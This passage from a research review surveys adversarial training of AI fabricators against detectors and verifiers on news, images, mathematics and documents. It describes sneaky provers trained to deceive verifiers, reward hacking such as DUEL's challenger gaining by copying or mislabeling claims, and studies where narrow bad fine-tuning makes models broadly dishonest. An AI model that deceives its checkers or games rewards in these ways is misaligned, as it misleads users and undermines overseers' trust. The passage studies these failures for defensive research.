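The repair results are consistent with some leakage. With the trained diagnosis, all five models succeeded at nearly the same rate, although DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters and the smallest has four billion. If the diagnosis only pointed to the error, the larger models should have made better use of it. But the leakage can't be complete, because nearly half the repairs on competition problems still failed. The rates could also be similar because missing information limited all the repairing models, if they didn't see the problem in the test either.

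Zou and colleagues don't say whether the five models saw the correct answer when they wrote their own diagnoses. If the models didn't see it, the comparison was unfair, because the trained model may have won by having the answer. Otherwise the comparison was fairer, but the trained model may have learned only to put more of the information it had into its diagnosis. Searching the diagnoses for the correct final answer would be a quick first check, and repeating the test without the answer key would be more thorough.

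### Testing a detector on its own opponent

The flawed solutions in the test came from the generator that the diagnosis role had trained against, and the two roles shared all their weights. The other five models had not trained against this generator. The trained model could therefore have done better because it had learned the kinds of errors this generator makes, without being better at finding errors in general. Zou and colleagues attribute its advantage to training on harder errors, but they did not compare it with a diagnosis role trained on easier ones.

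A model trained against one opponent can do poorly against others. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) found this with detectors for online influence campaigns. The researchers trained a detector against one type of attacker, froze it, and then trained new attackers to evade it. The detector missed 31% of the activity from new attackers of the same type and 64% from new attackers of another type. A detector trained with the paper's full training method missed at most 23% for any type.

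The detector in *Peer Pressure* scored 62.3% balanced accuracy on code from an attacker trained in a separate run. A baseline detector scored 59.3% on different examples, and *Peer Pressure* warns against treating the difference as a gain. A valid comparison would require both detectors to judge the same code from the separately trained attacker and the same safe code. The equivalent test for Hide and Seek Game would combine flawed solutions from an unrelated generator with correct solutions. The published test has no correct solutions, so it can't measure how often the diagnosis role raises false alarms, which its training did little to discourage.

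Natural errors would be an even harder test, because they aren't written to fit the generator's prompt. *RefCritic* (2025) also rewards its critic for both correct judgement and successful repair, and tests it on ProcessBench. The critic could identify wrong steps there without having trained on step-by-step labels. Zou and colleagues report no comparable result.

A detector in ordinary use also has no answer key. In the model card's example, the same model solves the problem first and its solution serves as the reference, so the diagnosis depends partly on whether the model can solve the problem. The original design makes more sense for tutoring, which Zou and colleagues suggest as an application, because a teacher usually has the answer and wants to know where the student went wrong. Running the released model on ProcessBench without reference answers would show how many natural errors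 it finds and how many correct solutions it wrongly flags.

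## The same game with fake news and false claims about images

Several groups have made a generator and a detector compete on news stories and unlabelled images, which, unlike mathematics problems, have no answer key. Their results matter for documents too, because most documents also lack ready-made questions and answers.

### RADAR: altered news articles

RADAR (Retrieval-Augmented Detector with Adversarial Refinement) dates from January 2026. Its generator is a language model that rewrites real news articles to contain factual errors. Its detector is DeBERTa-v3-base, a small text classifier that outputs a probability instead of a written verdict. Both retrieve articles from a database of true ones. The generator uses them as a guide to plausible reporting, while the detector reads the closest matches as evidence alongside the article it has to judge.

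The original adversarial networks were trained with gradients, which can adjust a pixel slightly. Gradients cannot pass through text, because a generator has to choose between whole words and cannot adjust "Monday" slightly. Reinforcement learning can estimate the missing signal from scores, as in *Hallucination Self-Play*, but that takes many samples. RADAR avoids the estimate by passing written criticism between the roles.

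Each of the six rounds goes as follows.

1. The generator rewrites a fixed set of real articles, using any feedback from the previous round.
2. The detector gives each rewrite a probability of being real, and software identifies the words that most influenced it.
3. If the detector found a rewrite implausible, a language model turns these results into a written critique for the generator's next prompt. Otherwise the generator sees only the score.
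4. The detector trains on all the rewrites, labelled fake, and on a matching number of real articles.
5. The generator trains on a rewrite that the detector thought was probably real.

A classifier cannot write prose, so the generator's own base model writes the critiques. In the published algorithm, each round ends with a single update on a single example, so the generator's weights are updated only six times in six rounds and barely change. Most of the generator's adaptation must therefore come through its prompt.

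The scores below are ROC-AUC, the percent chance that the detector rates a random fake article as less plausible than a random real one. Guessing scores 50. Unlike recall, ROC-AUC cannot rise just because the detector flags more articles.

| Who can search the database | First round | Last round | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70.2 | 72.0 | 1.8 |
| Generator only | 68.7 | 74.8 | 6.1 |
| Detector only | 70.9 | 80.3 | 9.4 |
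| Both | 72.3 | 87.0 | 14.7 |

Without evidence, the detector barely improved over six rounds of training. General-purpose models with seven or eight billion parameters scored between 62.3 and 74.1 with the same kind of search, and close to chance without it.

The adaptive feedback seems to have contributed much less than the search. When the developers removed the critiques and the examples of successful rewrites from the generator's prompt, the detector still reached 84.2. The first round has no feedback, so this version should also start from about 72.3. If so, about 12 of the 14.7 points came from further training on evidence, with a generator that hardly adapted. A run with a completely frozen generator would test this directly.

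The remaining 2.8 points are also close to the smallest difference the test can reliably measure. The test set has 402 real and 402 fake articles, and if the developers used all of them, each score is uncertain by about plus or minus 2.5 points. The result also depends heavily on the set-up. In a separate comparison of three generators with about four billion parameters each, the best detectors scored only 74.2 to 75.6. In that comparison, reading three retrieved articles worked better than reading one or five.

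### Fake news from an unfamiliar generator

*Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* (Chen, Huang and Dhingra, 2024) supplied the test articles, which are NBC News stories altered by GPT-4o. The main scores therefore already measure performance on another generator's output. RADAR's developers added a second test with articles altered by GPT-5.3 Instant, which had no part in the training, and found that their detector transferred to these articles better than the alternatives did.

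This is encouraging, because a detector that had learned only patterns specific to its training opponent should have done badly. But GPT-5.3 Instant was a fairly mild opponent. It received no feedback from the detector, and its prompt included sample rewrites, which may have made its output resemble familiar material. A harder test would train new attackers against the frozen detector, as in the study of online influence campaigns mentioned earlier. All of RADAR's test fakes are also altered versions of real stories, and entirely invented stories could be quite different.

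### Systems that change only the prompts

Two earlier systems improved written instructions rather than their models' weights. In *LLM-GAN* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5-turbo plays both generator and detector, and each role keeps a list of strategies that starts out empty. The generator alters real stories from a collection of 6,739 that the researchers took from the Chinese site Sina News. When the detector catches a fake, the generator reads the detector's explanation and revises its list. When the detector misses one, it reads the generator's account of what was false and revises its own list.

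In a second stage, the detector judges labelled items from the training split of the test datasets without an adversary, and another copy of the model explains the detector's mistakes. The next table gives macro-F1 on Weibo21, a collection of Chinese social media posts, and GossipCop, a collection of English celebrity news.

| Detector | Weibo21 | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo with examples in its prompt | 72.5 | 70.2 |
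| LLM-GAN, adversarial stage only | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| LLM-GAN, both stages | 80.4 | 82.3 |
| ARG, the best earlier detector compared | 78.4 | 79.0 |

The game improved the detector by 3.5 and 6.3 points, but the detector beat ARG only after the second stage, which used human labels. Wang and colleagues did not measure the generator, but they describe a text the detector missed in which only a person's name had changed. Better strategies would probably not have helped, because the detector had no articles to consult and such a text may contain nothing suspicious.

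*A Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework for Evolving Fake News Generation and Detection* (Tian, Ho and Chen, 2025) does test the generator. Its framework, SALF, imitates the steps of neural network training in words. A written assessment of the last attempt replaces the loss, a written suggestion replaces the gradient, and a revised prompt replaces the new weights. Tian and colleagues chose this approach partly because adversarial training of large models is expensive. It also works with models available only through a paid interface.

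The detector is a staged debate about whether an item is true, and a judge model picks the winner. The detector's prompts change only after a miss. The framework then extracts the generator's strategy from the generator's prompt and gives it to the debaters who argue that the item is fake. A detector in ordinary use would never have this information.

Tian and colleagues tested the rewritten items on five outside detectors that did not change. The average F1 for fake items fell by 53.4% (about 38 points) on Weibo21 and by 34.2% (about 15 points) on GossipCop. A second round of rewriting lowered ARG's F1 further, from 55.2 to 51.6 on Weibo21 and from 56.5 to 50.4 on GossipCop.

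The F1 score of SALF's own detector rose from 28.3 to 35.6 on Weibo21 and from 61.9 to 69.6 on GossipCop. The test seems to contain only fake items, because accuracy and recall are identical in every row. A detector that called everything fake would therefore have scored 100. Recall, the share of fakes caught, rose from 16.5% to 21.7% on Weibo21 and from 44.9% to 53.4% on GossipCop. The test doesn't show whether the detector also began to flag more real news.

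The generator clearly came out ahead here. Even the improved detector missed 78% of the rewritten items on Weibo21 and 47% on GossipCop. The share of GossipCop items that got past the debate rose from 55.1% after the first round of rewriting to 59.4% after the second. LLM-GAN doesn't show which side came out ahead, and neither do RADAR's scores by round, which describe only the detector.

SALF's generator starts from items that people had already labelled fake, and human readers found that 98% of a sample of rewrites kept the original meaning. The rewritten items were therefore about as false as before, so a detector that recognised the first version but not the second had probably relied on wording more than on facts. The readers' own F1 on GossipCop also fell, from 61.5 to 21.4. The generator became better at making a given falsehood credible, which is different from writing falsehoods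 that are hard to check against evidence.

### DUEL: two claims about one image

*DUEL* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a project at Meta, applies the game to images. Two copies of a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, play the challenger and the solver. The challenger writes a claim about an unlabelled image that should be true, then a second version that should be false but differ as little as possible from the first. The solver sees the image with one claim at a time, writes down its evidence and answers yes or no.

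The true and false claims differ only slightly so that the solver has to look at the image. It could easily reject a false claim about a purple elephant in a street scene from general knowledge. But for a chart, "The red bar is taller than the blue bar in 2015" and "The red bar is shorter than the blue bar in 2015" sound equally likely, so the solver can only tell which is true by checking the chart.

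The solver answers three times for each claim and learns through GRPO. Its reward depends on whether the answer matches the intended label and on how probable the model found its own words:

reward = ±(−average log-probability per token)

A token is a word or part of a word. The sign is plus for a correct answer and minus for a wrong one. The next table gives the reward for two typical per-token probabilities.

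| Solver's answer | 90% per token | 60% per token |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.11 | +0.51 |
| Wrong | −0.11 | −0.51 |

The extra signal is meant to give the solver something to learn from when all three answers agree, which would happen in about 86% of groups for a solver that is right 95% of the time. But it ranks answers by how predictable their wording is, not by how well they fit the image.

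The formula also conflicts with its description. Qiu and colleagues say it penalises confident errors, but the penalty is 0.11 for a confident error and 0.51 for a hesitant one. Elsewhere they describe a reward that shrinks towards zero as the solver's probability falls, so the code may use a different formula.

The challenger's reward is the solver's average reward with the sign reversed, plus a bonus for similar claims:

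bonus = 0.2 × exp(−5 × d)

Here d is the number of word changes divided by the length of the longer claim. The two claims about the bars each have eleven words and differ in one, so d is 0.09 and the bonus is about 0.13. The challenger uses this single result to update on every second step, but the solver updates on every step.

### What makes the false claim false

Qiu and colleagues write that the labels are "fixed by construction", which means that the first claim counts as true and the second as false because the prompt asked for them in that order. The published procedure doesn't test either claim, so it doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct.

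The rewards could even favour bad labels. Two identical claims have a d of zero, so they earn the largest possible bonus, 0.2. A consistent solver gives both the same answer, gets one right and one wrong, and earns roughly zero. The challenger therefore earns about 0.2 for copying its own sentence. For the genuine pair about the bars, a solver that confidently answers both correctly earns about 0.21, so the challenger gets about −0.08.

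Qiu and colleagues argue mathematically that a challenger facing a better solver always gains by making the two claims more alike. They present this as a curriculum that gets harder as the solver improves. But at its limit, the argument leads to two identical claims, which the solver couldn't tell apart with any image. The challenger can also gain by writing a false statement where a true one should be, because the solver then loses reward for correctly rejecting it.

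We don't know how often this happened, because nobody reports checking the claims by hand. Most labels may well have been right, since the challenger can stick to details it recognizes reliably, and training used a very low learning rate for only 5,000 steps. But at the start, the solver agreed with the intended labels only about 40% of the time, whereas guessing would give 50% because each pair has one "yes" and one "no". Wrong labels are one possible reason. Agreement rose to about 65% by step 2,000, which could mean that the solver had learned to check the images more carefully or that it had learned patterns in the challenger's writing.

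### DUEL's benchmark results

Qiu and colleagues tested the solver on eight benchmarks of questions about charts, diagrams, mathematics and general subjects. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the base model, average accuracy rose from 64.6% to 66.0%, compared with 65.5% for the best competing methods. The trained challenger also improved slightly, to 65.2%. Three other base models gained between 1.1 and 1.8 points, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

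The main model gained most on ChartQA (2.1 points) and AI2D (1.6). Its training used images from both datasets, but not their questions, so familiarity with the type of image may have helped. That can't be the whole explanation, because another model, InternVL3-8B, gained most on three mathematics benchmarks that supplied no training images.

The ablations removed one part of the method at a time. The averages here are plain means of the eight published scores.

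| Version | ChartQA | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 83.4 | 64.6 |
| Full method | 85.5 | 66.0 |
| Plain right-or-wrong reward | 85.1 | 65.4 |
| No bonus for similar claims | 84.6 | 65.1 |
| False claim written without seeing the true one | 82.7 | 64.6 |

The average gain disappeared entirely when the challenger wrote the false claim independently, which is good evidence for the paired design. It is weaker evidence that competition helps, because the challenger still trained against the solver in all these versions. Testing a frozen challenger that writes paired claims would show whether competition adds anything. The number of images seems to matter little, since 1,000 gave nearly the same result as 12,000.

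These benchmarks score answers to questions, whereas the solver practised judging whether a given claim about an image is true. The results therefore show a small general improvement in visual reasoning, but they don't measure how good the solver became at detecting false claims.

### What anchors the label

The systems differ in what they can take for granted before the generator writes anything.

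| System | Where the true material comes from | Why the altered version counts as false |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | Published news articles | The generator had instructions to change a fact |
| LLM-GAN, adversarial stage | Published news articles | The same |
| SALF | Not needed for the rewrites | People had labelled the original fake, and the rewrite should keep its meaning |
| DUEL | The model's own reading of an image | The challenger had instructions to make it false |

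RADAR has a firmer starting point than DUEL. If the original article is accurate, labeling a rewrite only requires comparing two similar texts to see whether the rewrite contradicts the original, without checking outside sources.

Chen and colleagues made this comparison in building the news test set. GPT-4o judged ten times whether each rewrite contradicted its original, and the researchers kept the rewrite only if more than eight of the verdicts were yes. Even so, 29 of the 431 final rewrites (about 7%) contained no real contradiction, and the researchers removed them by hand. The share of failed rewrites was about the same in the first and last rounds, although the researchers kept the most plausible-looking rewrite in each round. This suggests that a filter in every round can stop failed rewrites from accumulating. In a separate check, people with access to Google judged 100 shuffled,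 unlabelled articles and were right 99% of the time.

RADAR's published training algorithm has no such filter and labels every rewrite fake. It also trains the generator to imitate rewrites that the detector accepts. Mislabeled rewrites tend to be concentrated among these, so the generator could learn to paraphrase.

A contradiction filter would help DUEL less. It would remove copied and reworded claims, since two contradictory claims cannot both be true. But it could not identify which claim was false, because the "true" claim is only unverified output from the challenger. *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026) addresses this by starting from clean pairs of images and captions, so that the true statement doesn't come from the model being trained. This requires captions, which DUEL was designed to work without.

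*Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) also filters a model's own output. It has the model answer each practice question four times without the image, and drops the question if more than half of the answers are correct. This directly tests whether a question requires the image, which DUEL only encourages through similar wording. But the same model describes the image and checks individual claims about it, so a mistake in its vision could pass both steps.

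The news systems suggest a way to start training for faithfulness to documents without questions and known answers. A sentence taken from the document is faithful by definition, as long as it keeps its meaning out of context. A generator could alter that sentence, and a second model could check that the new version contradicts the original. A hospital could run this loop on its own records. The loop would also allow the subtle errors that *Hallucination Self-Play* does not reward. It would not cover unsupported additions, like the museum's café, because comparing two sentences cannot show that the rest of the document never mentions them.

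## Whether the model that writes answers becomes more faithful

A hospital that ran such a loop on its own records would get a better detector, but the model that answers staff questions would make as many mistakes as before. Neither such a loop nor *Hallucination Self-Play* rewards a model for writing faithful answers.

Training a model to fabricate answers might still make it slightly more faithful. A model has to read a document closely to write an answer that is only slightly wrong, and the trained challenger in DUEL improved slightly at ordinary questions about images. But a model that reads more closely doesn't necessarily report what it has read. Making the writer more faithful requires adding another role to the training loop, or at least a reward for faithful answers. Researchers at OpenAI added such a role for mathematics in 2024, and three later projects rewarded faithful answers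 from documents.

### Prover-verifier games

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a large model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems, as in ordinary training. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones.

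The remedy is a game with three roles. A small *verifier* scores how likely a solution is to be correct. A *sneaky prover* earns rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, much like the generators in earlier sections. The new role is a *helpful prover*, which earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. One large model plays both provers under different prompts. All the models are from the GPT-4 family, and the main verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute.

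Each round has three steps.

1. The researchers train a verifier on solutions to the same problem, some correct and some incorrect, until it scores the correct ones higher.
2. They train the prover by reinforcement learning against this verifier, giving it the helpful or the sneaky prompt at random.
3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start again from the original weights of both models.

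Only the collection of solutions carries over from round to round. The provers and the verifier work on different problems, and solutions are graded against an answer key.

The prover writes a batch of solutions for each problem and role. Each solution's reward depends on how far its verifier score is above or below the batch average. The table uses a solution that scores 1.5 above that average.

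| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1.5 above average | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Incorrect, 1.5 above average | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Average or below, correct or not | −1 | −1 |

Under the last row, the helpful prover loses a point for a correct solution if the verifier gives it a low score. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a rule that put correctness first, in which a solution that suited the prover's role earned the verifier's score and any other solution earned a fixed low reward. This worked worse, probably because the two provers soon developed different styles. A very small classifier could tell which prover had written a solution, so a verifier could do well by recognising the writer instead of checking the mathematics. Under the rule in the table, the same kind of classifier identified the prover almost perfectly at the end of the first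 round, but its accuracy was close to chance throughout the last.

*Hallucination Self-Play* could have a similar problem. A trained generator writes its false answers and an untrained model writes the faithful ones, so the detector may partly have learned to tell the two models apart. But it must have learned something else too, because it improved on RAGTruth, where neither model wrote the answers.

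Kirchner and colleagues want the game to meet two conditions. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write. They prove that both conditions hold exactly when the game is in equilibrium, with the verifier choosing its strategy first and the provers then responding as well as they can. Soundness holds in equilibrium because, if the verifier gave even partial credit to an incorrect solution, the sneaky prover could earn more by switching to it. The theorem assumes that the provers can produce any solution. Real training doesn't guarantee this and can only make successful deceptions harder to find.

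### What the three roles gained

To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers that shared no weights with a helpful one. These provers generally needed more training to deceive verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, measured by pretraining compute, none of them succeeded within 8,000 steps in any round after the initial one. A verifier a tenth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until round 4.

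The difference in size between the prover and the verifier seems to matter. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten thousand times smaller than the prover, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they also say that better training settings might have fixed these runs. If their suspicion is right, the usual practice of starting both roles from the same base model, as *Hallucination Self-Play* does, has a drawback.

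OpenAI reports that the helpful prover also became more accurate over the rounds, but gained only half as much as a model trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the final accuracies at 60% for the prover and 80% for the other model, which would imply a starting point of about 40%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. A plain reward for correctness was therefore better for anyone who only wants correct answers, but the game kept the solutions easy to check.

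The evidence for this comes from a study in which 75 people made 15,983 judgements of solutions, with a limit of 45 seconds for each. Each person saw a balance of correct and incorrect solutions. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they judged them as well as they judged the original model's solutions, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. The study left out problems for which all the sampled solutions were right or all were wrong, about a third in each round, so it provides little evidence about the easiest and hardest problems.

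The sneaky prover's errors became more localised. GPT-4 rated short portions of its solutions, and the average rating rose over the rounds, while the worst portion of each solution still rated very low. In one late example, the prover divided 1,150 square feet by 400 and got 3.25 gallons of paint instead of 2.875, so it rounded up to four gallons instead of three. But another late solution that the verifier scored highly made an obvious error, treating November as having 11 days.

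People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as training went on, but this result is much less firm than the one for helpful solutions. It comes from a much smaller pilot study, which Kirchner and colleagues call "potentially flawed". Ten people judged the solutions with a one-minute limit, and they saw the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue could explain the decline, although practice should have made them better at judging later rounds.

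### Separating the answer from the explanation

Part of the legibility tax may arise because one model must both find the answer and explain it. Kim and Lee split these tasks between two models. They first trained a solver for correctness and froze it. A second model, the *translator*, then rewrote each solution in a form that a small verifier could check. The translator also had a sneaky role, in which it argued for a wrong answer.

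| Model | Accuracy on school problems |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| The same solver with the translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

Adding the translator barely reduced accuracy. The ordinary game did much worse here than in the original study, perhaps because the prover in this version could not reason before writing its solution, as Kim and Lee acknowledge. They didn't test the translated solutions on people, so it is unclear whether people would find them easier to check.

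Kim and Lee call a translator "faithful" when it keeps the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong. Their translator did so 99.8% of the time. A translator like this can make a mistake easier to catch but cannot correct the mistake. The same division of work might suit answers from documents, with one model writing the answer and another attaching the evidence for each claim. The model writing the answer would still need its own training to make fewer mistakes.

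### GenDiE: one model writes and scores

The first of the three document projects, GenDiE (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Generate, Discriminate, Evolve*), uses one model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, to both write and score sentences. A sentence's score is the average log-probability the model assigns to its tokens, given the question, the passages and the preceding sentences.

The model is trained on pairs of sentences that could each continue the same answer. Training makes the better sentence more likely and increases its odds relative to the worse one. In the first of three iterations, the better sentence comes from a human-written answer, and the worse one comes from the model's own attempt, written without the passages. In later iterations, the model writes three candidates for each next sentence, which produces a branching tree of answers. The researchers pick the complete answer that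 best matches the known answer, then pair each of its sentences with an alternative the model scored lower.

The worse sentences in this method are guesses from memory or weaker attempts at a good answer, not deliberate fabrications. The method needs human answers throughout, first as examples and later to choose among the model's own answers.

Li and colleagues used an automatic detector called AlignScore to measure faithfulness on ASQA, a collection of questions that need paragraph-long answers. They also used ConFiQA, whose passages contain altered facts, so that a model scores well only if it follows the passage instead of its memory. Both models in the table used the same search method to choose their words.

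| Training | Faithfulness on ASQA | Correct answers on ConFiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on human answers | 73.9 | 59.7% |
| GenDiE | 82.3 | 81.0% |

When the model used its own scores to choose between whole sentences as it wrote, these figures rose to 84.9% and 84.6%, but this required more computation.

The self-generated data accounts for only part of the gain. A control version kept the human-written sentences as its targets in every iteration. Without any search, ordinary fine-tuning scored 65.3 for faithfulness on ASQA, the control 71.7 and GenDiE 73.9. About three quarters of the improvement on this test therefore came from learning to prefer one sentence over another, and the rest from training on the model's own sentences. The self-generated data mattered more on ConFiQA, where GenDiE's share of correct answers was 8.5 percentage points higher than the control's.

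Scoring whole answers instead of sentences made the model less faithful on ASQA than ordinary fine-tuning did. In one example, the version trained on whole answers correctly dated the first iPhone but then called it "sleek and stylish", which the passages did not support. Such an addition can be easy to miss when the whole answer gets a single score.

The model appears to do its own scoring reasonably well. When Li and colleagues used a separate 11-billion-parameter detector to choose the pairs for one iteration, faithfulness on ASQA was only 0.7 points higher than when the model chose them itself. But they did not test the model's scores on human-labelled hallucinations, so the experiment doesn't show how good a detector it became.

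### REFO: a frozen detector ranks successive versions

*REFO* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing detector, HHEM-2.1-Open, without training it. Each of the five main rounds starts with 1,000 search queries and passages. The model first answers each query with and without the passage, and learns to prefer the answer it wrote with the passage. Then the current and previous versions of the model both answer with the passage, and the model learns to prefer the current version's answer.

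A newer answer is not necessarily better, so the detector filters the pairs. It scores both answers, and a pair stays in the training set only if the preferred answer scores higher by a set margin. The "false" answer in each pair is again an attempt at a correct one, written either from memory or by an older version of the writer.

One test, NQ-Swap, replaces the true answer in each passage with a different one. The score is the share of responses that contain the replacement.

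| Model | NQ-Swap before | NQ-Swap after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 73.5% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 84.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.8% | 87.8% |

Instruction following stayed about the same or improved slightly. Some of the gain may predate the loop, because Wang and colleagues say their starting model had already received some fine-tuning for faithfulness.

A writer trained against a frozen detector may learn which errors the detector misses. These results are reassuring because NQ-Swap checks the response for the expected words and doesn't use the detector. But a response passes if it contains those words, whatever else it includes. For example, a response that gave the museum's correct opening year and then invented a café would get full marks. The experiments therefore show that the models rely more on the passage for the main answer, but not that they add fewer unsupported details.

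### MARCH: a checker that cannot see the answer

*MARCH* (2026) is by Li, Zhang and colleagues, a different group with similar names. They argue that a detector shown both the document and the answer tends to accept the answer, so they never show the answer to their checker. A single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the main experiments, fills all three roles.

1. The *solver* answers a question from a set of documents.
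2. The *proposer* turns each important number in the answer into a question. "The museum opened in 1962" would become "In which year did the museum open?"
3. The *checker* answers these questions several times from the documents alone, and the majority answer counts.

The reward is 0 if every number matches and −1 if any number differs. The same reward trains both the solver's answer and the checker's responses, so the two roles cooperate and no role is trained to deceive another. Training needs no human answers.

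The table shows the share of responses that a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, judged consistent with the evidence. The first row averages the results on the three RAGTruth tasks and FaithBench, another collection of hallucinations. Li and colleagues trained one version on biomedical questions and another on general ones.

| Test | Before | Biomedical training | General training |
|---|---|---|---|
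| RAGTruth and FaithBench | 55.2% | 74.9% | 75.2% |
| FACTS Grounding (long documents) | 57.1% | 85.2% | 80.1% |

These gains are large but somewhat overstated, because Li and colleagues saved the model every 20 steps and reported the version with the highest average score on the test benchmarks. It would be fairer to choose the version using separate data.

The model also became better at judging other models' answers. Its accuracy on ContextualJudgeBench, where the model picks the better of two responses, rose from 29.7% to about 52%. MARCH therefore provides evidence that the model improved at both writing and judging, though this benchmark does not measure whether it can tell if a single claim is supported.

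Training the checker as well as the solver helped more with the biomedical data than with the general data. With the biomedical data, it raised all three RAGTruth scores by 2 to 7 points. With the general data, those scores barely changed and the score on long documents fell from 80.1% to 76.6%, although the model got better at questions that require combining several documents.

The model can also increase its reward by including fewer numbers. If each number independently has a 95% chance of matching, an answer with ten numbers avoids the penalty 60% of the time, and one with three avoids it 86% of the time. The proposer did ask fewer questions as training went on, which Li and colleagues describe as "less said, less leaked". Telling it to ask at least three questions largely stopped the decline. A writer that becomes more faithful by saying less may still be useful, but a test of faithfulness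 should also measure how much of the question each answer covers.

Hiding the answer prevents the checker from copying the solver's mistake, but if the two share weights, they may well misread a table in the same way. The numbers then match, and the reward reinforces the error. The checks also cover only numbers, so an answer with invented names or opinions is penalized only if it also gets a number wrong.

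### Whether a fabricator would help these writers

| Method | Trains a model to write answers | Trains a detector | Has a deliberate fabricator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination Self-Play | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prover-verifier games | Yes, in mathematics | Yes | Yes |
| GenDiE | Yes | Yes, as part of the writer | No |
| REFO | Yes | No | No |
| MARCH | Yes | Yes, with the writer's weights | No |

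All three document projects made the writer more faithful without a deliberate fabricator, so a fabricator isn't necessary. It might still help, because the writer can only learn from errors that its judge detects. To find out, researchers could run REFO once with the detector from *Hallucination Self-Play* and once with the same detector before self-play, then have people check the answers. If the writer trained with the self-play detector makes fewer errors, practice against a fabricator has made the answers more faithful.

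### Whether trained dishonesty spreads

Training a model to fabricate could also do harm if the model then fabricates in its ordinary answers too. Several experiments show that training a model to give bad answers on one narrow task can make it give bad answers on others. In the best-known example, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of unrelated questions, up from 0%, according to *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of how models describe themselves.

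*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that mixing 1% of bad examples into an otherwise ordinary training set was enough to make the model dishonest in other situations, such as when it was under pressure to lie. Honest behaviour fell by more than 20%, according to the summary in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports substantial dishonesty after mixing in 1% to 5% of bad examples from mathematics, coding and medicine. Subtle, plausible errors had this effect as well as severe ones, which is worrying because a hallucination generator is trained to produce subtle errors.

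These experiments are a poor match for the loops in one respect. Their bad examples look like normal replies to normal requests, so the model may learn to behave that way by default. By contrast, *Hallucination Self-Play* explicitly instructs its generator to write something false, and the sneaky prover is prompted to include a subtle flaw as a study aid. A model could get better at following such instructions without becoming less honest when nobody asks it to lie.

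Researchers have used this difference deliberately in inoculation prompting, where they add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and leave it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), subtitled "Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment", proposes that this keeps a model from learning to misbehave unprompted. A second *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), about eliciting traits during training, found that models trained on insecure code with such a request very rarely misbehaved by default.

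The protection is incomplete. In the second study, telling the model that it was evil easily brought the bad behaviour back. A prompt that only mentioned writing code also did so to some extent, even when it asked for secure code. For a generator, the trigger might be any prompt that contains a question and some passages, which nearly every prompt to a document assistant does.

The first study also used only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates fixed examples, whereas the generators in most of these loops learn by reinforcement. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reviews later work and describes the protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning as only partial. It also cites evidence that some of the benefit comes from training with a fixed prompt, whatever its content. If so, the generator's fixed instructions may help to contain its habits, but this would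 be less reassuring, because the model would have tied the behaviour to a familiar prompt without necessarily learning when lying is appropriate.

### What separate weights prevent

It is safest to keep the generator's weights separate from those of any model people rely on, as Yang and colleagues do. An update that makes the generator better at fabricating then cannot directly change the detector or a separate model that writes answers. Hide and Seek Game lacks this protection because it uses shared weights.

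In prover-verifier games, the helpful prover's accuracy rose for most of each round, then fell towards the end. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that this may be because it shared its weights with the sneaky prover, which was learning to give wrong answers at the same time. They didn't train a separate helpful prover to test this.

Separate adapters require fewer resources than separate models. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) uses an adapter in place of a prompt to bring out the unwanted trait during training, so that training puts less pressure on the rest of the model to learn it. The basic version strongly suppressed the trait, but the model also retained less of the behaviour the researchers wanted to teach. The study did not test a fabricator, so it gives only a rough idea of how well the approach would work for one.

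Separate weights don't stop errors from passing between models through the training data. A true statement mislabelled as false still trains the detector to score similar true statements as false, and a writer trained on those scores would then learn to avoid such statements.

They also do not make the generator safer to use. Someone might reuse it as an ordinary assistant, perhaps because it writes fluently about documents, and the experiments with *Hallucination Self-Play* do not show how it would behave. A direct test would use a normal prompt to ask the generator from each round to answer a few hundred questions faithfully, then compare its hallucination rate with the base model's.

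## Why self-play training stalls or collapses

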